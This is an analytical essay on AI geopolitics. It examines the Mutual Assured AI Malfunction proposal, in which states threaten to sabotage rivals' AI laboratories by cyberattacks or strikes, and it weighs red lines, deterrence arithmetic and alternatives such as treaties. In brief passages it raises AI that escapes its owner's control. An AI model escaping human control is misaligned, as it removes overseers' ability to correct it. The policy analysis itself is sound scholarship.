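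### Attacking because of a false belief

Like Burdette and Demelash, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND collection, thinks leaders' expectations about AGI matter more than the technology. The editors conclude that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, similarly warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

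The 1980s provide a partial test of whether a state would attack when its nuclear deterrent is threatened. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, new missiles might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Bracken says that American advances in missiles, missile defence and submarine hunting created paranoia in Moscow and led to dangerous nuclear practices. The Soviet Union still didn't attack. It had time to protect its forces, and an attack would have been suicidal.

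China may be responding in a similar way. In 2019 American military intelligence expected China to at least double its arsenal within a decade, and Bracken thought this might reflect Beijing's fear of AI that could find its missiles. China's arsenal has since grown faster than forecast. But building more missiles takes years, so it would do little to help a government that came to believe during a fast takeoff that it had only weeks left.

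## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: threatened sabotage as a deterrent

A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent within weeks couldn't build new missiles in time, but it might still be able to sabotage the AI laboratory it feared. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed making such sabotage a standing threat. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each major power knows that its rivals will disable any project that looks like a bid for AI dominance, so none attempts one.

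### The proposal

The argument is that a state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it may be able to dominate all the others, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone, including the state's own allies. Rivals who fear either outcome have a reason to act before the project is finished, and promises of peaceful use won't change their minds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by American promises. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on foreign technology and prepare attacks on it. A government could therefore have the means to sabotage a laboratory before its leaders had thought much about superintelligence.

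Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of measures that a state worried about a rival's AI project could take. The first is spying on the laboratory. Next, hackers or insiders covertly sabotage its data, models or training runs. If that fails, the state can openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations. The next step is missile strikes on data centres, although they thought these would probably be unnecessary. The last is threats against targets unrelated to AI.

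They used this ladder to argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission had recommended four months earlier. In one of their scenarios, the United States outpaces China, avoids sabotage and keeps control of its AI, but never develops superintelligence or a decisive weapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. They thought such a project would typically lead to extreme escalation and, at worst, to human extinction.

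The three also proposed ways to make sabotage less likely to start a war. Governments should tell one another which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They should improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should also let rivals inspect some sites, to help the rivals tell a dangerous project from computers that serve ordinary customers.

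### A forecast and a policy

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. A defender of the proposal agreed in the comments that the MAIM paper could have been clearer, and then separated the two. The forecast is that states can cripple one another's large AI projects and will want to if a big gap opens between them. The recommendation is that states should keep their projects vulnerable, even once they could hide or protect them.

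There was little evidence for the forecast by December 2026. No government was publicly known to have sabotaged a foreign laboratory to prevent superintelligence, or to have threatened to. But no laboratory had fully automated its research, so the situation that is supposed to trigger sabotage hadn't arisen.

American officials also didn't talk as if MAIM were in effect. Jay Clayton rejected a pause because other countries would carry on. Under MAIM, the United States could pause and sabotage any country that didn't. Clayton's argument makes sense only if such threats wouldn't work or he hadn't considered them.

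A forecast that states will sabotage one another's AI projects doesn't establish that they should make sabotage a declared policy. Agreeing on the rules in advance could prevent some wars if states would sabotage one another anyway, but declaring the policy would create a new danger if they otherwise wouldn't.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name imitates Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. MAD deters through retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state attacks before its rival completes its project. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and doubt that AI has them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these features matter only for retaliation. The last column of the table extends their reply to all seven.

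| What helps nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about AI | Does prevention need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Progress is gradual | Yes, at least roughly |
| An attack that everyone can see | Laboratories may hide their work | Yes |
| A known attacker | AI attacks may be hard to trace | Not to cause a delay, but it helps in making demands |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Nobody knows what AI attacks could destroy | Only if the leader might strike first |
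| A response that almost always works | Laboratories can move or rebuild | Yes |
| Weapons that stay under control | AI may escape its owner | No, and the danger is a further reason to attack |
| Rules that both sides understand | Few governments think in these terms | Yes |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a state can delay a laboratory without revealing who did it. But they also want states to use early, mild attacks to warn the leader that it has crossed a line. An unexplained training failure wouldn't work as a warning, because large computer systems often fail by themselves. A saboteur therefore can't easily make a demand while staying hidden.

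The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by RAND's Michael Mazarr, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first, whereas nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike. A state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack can wait to check whether a warning is real, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act while it can still stop its rival's project.

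Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is discouraging because threats didn't persuade Iran to give up its enrichment plants, and a second round of bombing followed the first, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

### Red lines

Hendrycks and Khoja propose as their main red line an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI only assists people. By that definition, Anthropic had not crossed the line in August 2026, because Claude did none of the company's AI research fully autonomously. The definition would be easy to evade. If AI did nearly all the work at ten times the old pace, a laboratory could keep a few people nominally in charge and claim that it had not crossed the line.

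Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". The leader advances in small steps, and no single step seems worth a war.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that the red line may come too late. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarize his argument, a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. They answer that most projections have recursion taking months to years, and that greater openness between laboratories would let states agree on earlier red lines. But even a takeoff that lasts months may leave a short warning window, such as the four months in the earlier example.

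Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line does not have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also influence behaviour despite using vague words such as "reasonable".

These examples only partly answer the objection. When hackers shut down a power grid, both governments know it has happened and only the response is in doubt, whereas a laboratory's rivals may not know that it has automated its research.

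A visible red line would avoid that problem. The defender in Wildeford and Delaney's comments suggests threatening any project that tries to build a large underground data centre, which satellites could probably spot during excavation. But officials in the United Arab Emirates are considering underground halls for their AI campus because Iran has fired drones at data centres in the Gulf. Under this rule, rivals might mistake protection against drones for an attempt at world domination.

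### Whether the threat would deter

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), objects that a state is about as badly off if it gives up a project as if the project is sabotaged. It loses the project either way, so it might as well try.

An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to the leader, the project costs 10, and holding back is worth nothing. If the leader expects an 80% chance that sabotage will stop the project, the expected value of racing is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. That is more than holding back is worth, so the leader races. The table shows what happens under different assumptions.

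| Chance of being stopped | Other conditions | Value of racing | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 10 | 0 |
| 95% | None | −5 | 0 |
| 80% | The leader loses a further 20 if stopped | −6 | 0 |
| 80% | Rivals reward restraint with benefits worth 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 50% | The leader spends 20 on protection | 20 | 0 |

The threat of sabotage deters the leader by itself only if the leader is almost sure that sabotage would stop its project. To be 95% sure, it would have to believe that its rival is about 97% likely to attack and that an attack is about 97% likely to work. With the invented probabilities in the first section, the rival stopped the project only about 10% of the time, which would make racing worth about 80. A less reliable threat can work if it is combined with a punishment or a reward.

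Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a state that races anyway. Threatening to sabotage the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, might persuade the leader to use safer ones. The leader would also have to spend money on protection against sabotage that it could have spent on research. If it kept going despite warnings, other states would know that it was hostile and could justify stronger measures.

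The last of these seems weakest, because a state that feared its rival and did not want to dominate anyone might also keep going. The point about methods is more persuasive, because a laboratory can sometimes choose between a risky approach and a slower one, and a likely attack on the risky one would affect that choice.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would delay the leader enough, since the leader can rebuild data centres or train its models elsewhere. A hacking attack on files would probably delay the leader by only days or weeks, so a rival would have to attack repeatedly. If the leader lost one month in every three to these attacks, research running at ten times the old pace would slow to about 6.7 times, and the four-month warning window would become six months. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can check one another's projects. To achieve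 that with sabotage alone, hackers would have to keep finding new ways into a laboratory that had already caught them several times.

### Hardening and haste

In the last row of the table, the leader gives up 20 for protection, cuts the chance of being stopped from 80% to 50%, and is better off than before. That much protection is worthwhile if the leader gives up less than 30 for it. Hendrycks and Khoja think it isn't worthwhile for now, because the largest data centres are so big and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and defending everything else would take time and effort that the leader needs for the race. They would also treat heavy protection as a provocation.

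Events in 2026 partly support both sides. Attacks on data centres in the Gulf and Russia led the Emirates and Yandex to plan to spread their computers over more sites, but that takes a long time. A threat of sabotage may therefore work best before anyone has carried it out.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's original proposal also has two aims that are in tension: keeping laboratories exposed to sabotage by other states and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Much of the security that would stop terrorists from stealing a model would also hinder foreign spies. A rival state would then have to guess whether a laboratory's security was meant to stop terrorists or other states.

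Rehman and colleagues add that a leader which reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike could probably prevent the strike, so the threat gives it a reason to hurry and to hide how close it is. If takeoff lasts months to years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, the leader can't easily finish before its rivals' hackers strike. If it lasts weeks, the threat may do more to speed up the project than to stop it.

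### Acting on ambiguous evidence

Many critics don't believe that a government would start a war over a training run. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They also point out that people regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. These objections are weaker against hidden sabotage, though that causes shorter delays.

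Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change as governments come to understand the stakes, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. In their view, a state that sabotages another's pursuit of total dominance is defending itself against aggression. They also argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM.

That last reply is only half right. Rivals might well panic without a policy, but a state that wants a reliable threat must have hackers inside the other side's networks before a crisis begins. A leader who finds them there can't tell whether they came to spy, steal or destroy. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia.

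A forum post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, claims that MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Whether MAIM settles into one depends on what the rival can see. This example uses the numbers from the table, with a 95% chance that sabotage stops a race. It assumes that an act of sabotage lowers the rival's payoff by 15, whether or not the leader is racing, and that losing the race lowers it by 100.

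A rival that can see everything will attack the leader if the leader races, and only then. The leader knows this and holds back, so no sabotage takes place. Neither side could gain by acting differently.

That peaceful outcome is no longer an equilibrium if the rival can't see what the leader is doing. The leader will race if it expects no attack, because racing is then worth 90 to it. If it expects an attack, it holds back, and the attack is wasted. In the only equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably. The leader races 16% of the time, which makes the rival indifferent between attacking and waiting, and the rival attacks 95% of the time, which makes the leader indifferent between racing and holding back. About 84% of attacks therefore hit a leader that is holding back.

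If the post means that no equilibrium exists, it is wrong. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one, provided that players can choose at random. But the post is right that the equilibrium may not be peaceful. In this example, the sabotage is highly effective and the rival is willing to use it, yet the policy still fails because the rival can't see the other state's progress. Arnold's objection that states can't reliably observe one another is therefore more serious than doubts about the exact wording of a red line.

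### Whether the leader should accept it

Wildeford and Delaney outline an alternative to MAIM in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its laboratories, and makes its progress hard to follow. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. Accepting MAIM would preserve the current balance of power, and the United States would give up the chance to use AI to make the world more democratic. A president who slowed down because of a Chinese threat might also appear to have given in to blackmail.

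*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war, and that the winner may not be able to dominate the losers completely. They think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could bring most of the benefits at much less risk. If they are right, the United States would lose little by holding back, which makes MAIM easier to accept. But China would also have less reason to sabotage an American project that couldn't dominate it, so its threat to do so would be less believable.

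### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Karl Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection considers the same problem from the leading state's side. He groups that state's options for avoiding a preventive attack into three types, which are protecting the project, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival.

Protection includes missile defences, secrecy, stronger buildings, better computer security and spare capacity. The leader has to pay for most of it in advance, even if nobody ever attacks, and one neglected weakness can make the rest useless. Mueller notes that a low chance of success doesn't deter an attacker if attacking is cheap. If success is worth 100 times what a hacking attempt costs the rival, a 2% chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

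Threats may cost less, because the United States and China already have large armed forces. They are more believable against a large attack than against a small or anonymous one. Mueller points out that threatening to damage the attacker's AI laboratories in return might not deter a state that is losing the race, since it might welcome the chance to give up its weak project to destroy a stronger one.

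A leader trying to avoid sabotage could place its data centres near civilians. An attack would then be more likely to escalate, which would make the leader's threat to retaliate more believable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend keeping data centres away from civilians, because they want sabotage to remain possible without starting a war.

Reassurance means making peace more attractive to the rival. The leader might exchange technology, open some of its work to outsiders, or leave its data centres vulnerable so that others could punish it later. Mueller thinks it would be ambitious to expect Beijing to welcome American leadership in AI now. Reputations change slowly, and people trust actions more than words. Rewards work best if they continue only as long as both sides behave well. Exposing American data centres would also be difficult because they are numerous and privately owned.

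These approaches can conflict. A leader can't make its laboratories both as safe and as exposed as possible, and openness that calms a rival may also show it where to strike. Mueller favors measures that avoid these conflicts and give a rival little to fear, such as better ways to trace attacks and more resilient computer systems. Hendrycks and Khoja would disagree with Mueller about resilience in at least some cases, because a project that can survive sabotage is a threat to rivals who rely on sabotage for their safety, even if the project has no weapons.

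Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. Trump's order that agencies call all AI "super intelligence" does the opposite. Mueller doubts that governments could lower expectations much anyway, because AI companies influence those expectations more and attract investors by making big promises.

The leader may not need any of this if its rival isn't planning an attack. Mueller thinks China might be happy to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what it can, and then put the technology to better use. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. If China is waiting because it expects to steal or copy the technology, strong protection against spies could do harm by making it less willing to wait.

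### Riding out the transition

RAND researchers have since developed alternatives to MAIM based on protection and reassurance. Under Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, a state would rely on resilience and on countering an enemy's AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. They took the idea from the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

MAIM requires a government's own laboratories to stay vulnerable to attack, while Rideout makes them hard to attack. If the United States leads, successful Rideout protects an American takeoff from outside interference. Rideout also gives the United States a way to cope with the result if China leads, without resorting to bombing.

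Mazarr's essay proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other's progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would allow one state to dominate. He worries more about terrorists with engineered diseases, or AI that escapes control, than about a sudden shift in power.

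If he is right about the pace, neither side has much reason to break the promise. He concedes that a single clear threshold could change both sides' calculations. A promise not to attack would be least reliable in a fast takeoff, because a state that expected to lose permanently would have little to gain by keeping its word. If it kept its word anyway, the takeoff would go ahead unopposed.

### Shared benefits, joint projects and limits

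In the deterrence example, rivals rewarded restraint with benefits worth 15. The leader could also reward its rivals for leaving it alone by offering them part of what it gains, such as cheap medicines or a share of its profits. Such an offer may keep the peace for a while, but the leader could withdraw it if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. The takeoff also remains unilateral, because the leader keeps the power.

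Each member of a joint project would have its own staff in the laboratory and its own copy of the model. A project that included both the United States and China would remove the main reason for either to attack. Mueller suggests that even a group without China might reassure Beijing if Beijing expected America's allies to restrain Washington. States outside the project would still face a takeoff by others. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt nor steal the leading models. A joint project would therefore need to offer Russia something too.

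States could also agree on limits, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Mueller, explain why this is harder than nuclear arms control. A nuclear inspector can visit a power station without learning much about a country's armed forces. An AI inspector might have to see algorithms and data that both armies and companies rely on. They say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, and suggest that the leading states and companies form a cartel to set standards that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They assume no major power will reach an important milestone long before the others. Their cartel might make weapons easier to count, but it wouldn't prevent a takeoff inside a civilian laboratory.

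Researchers at MIRI published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used. The draft restricts research because better algorithms would weaken the limit on training. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency every year, a training run at the limit would after three years match one that needs 27 times as much computing power today. The researchers thought the plan was technically sufficient but admitted that governments lacked the political will to adopt it.

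Any such agreement also needs a way to deal with a state that refuses to join or cheats. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Refining MAIM* starts from that article, and MAIM has a lot in common with Yudkowsky's proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and that threats of sabotage are therefore a route to a treaty.

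A treaty would fix some of MAIM's problems. The parties would agree on the red line in advance, and inspectors would help them tell whether anyone had crossed it. In the earlier game, better information alone eliminated the frequent attacks. Bombing a small country that broke the rules would still be grave, but other nuclear powers might support it. Enforcing the treaty against the United States or China would carry the same nuclear risks as any other attack on them.

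The table gives the likely result if each approach succeeds in preventing an attack. These are judgements, and they assume that one state would otherwise be well ahead.

| Approach | Would there still be a unilateral takeoff? |
|---|---|
| Protecting laboratories or threatening retaliation | Yes |
| AGI Rideout, adopted by the leader | Yes, though rivals could adopt it too and limit the damage |
| Mutual promises not to attack | Yes, unless progress is slow enough for rivals to keep up |
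| Sharing profits or products | Yes |
| Sharing models and computing power | No, as long as the leader keeps sharing |
| A joint project | Not among its members, but outsiders would still face one |
| Verified limits on AI development | No, while the limits hold |
| MAIM, accepted by all the major powers | No, while the threat deters |
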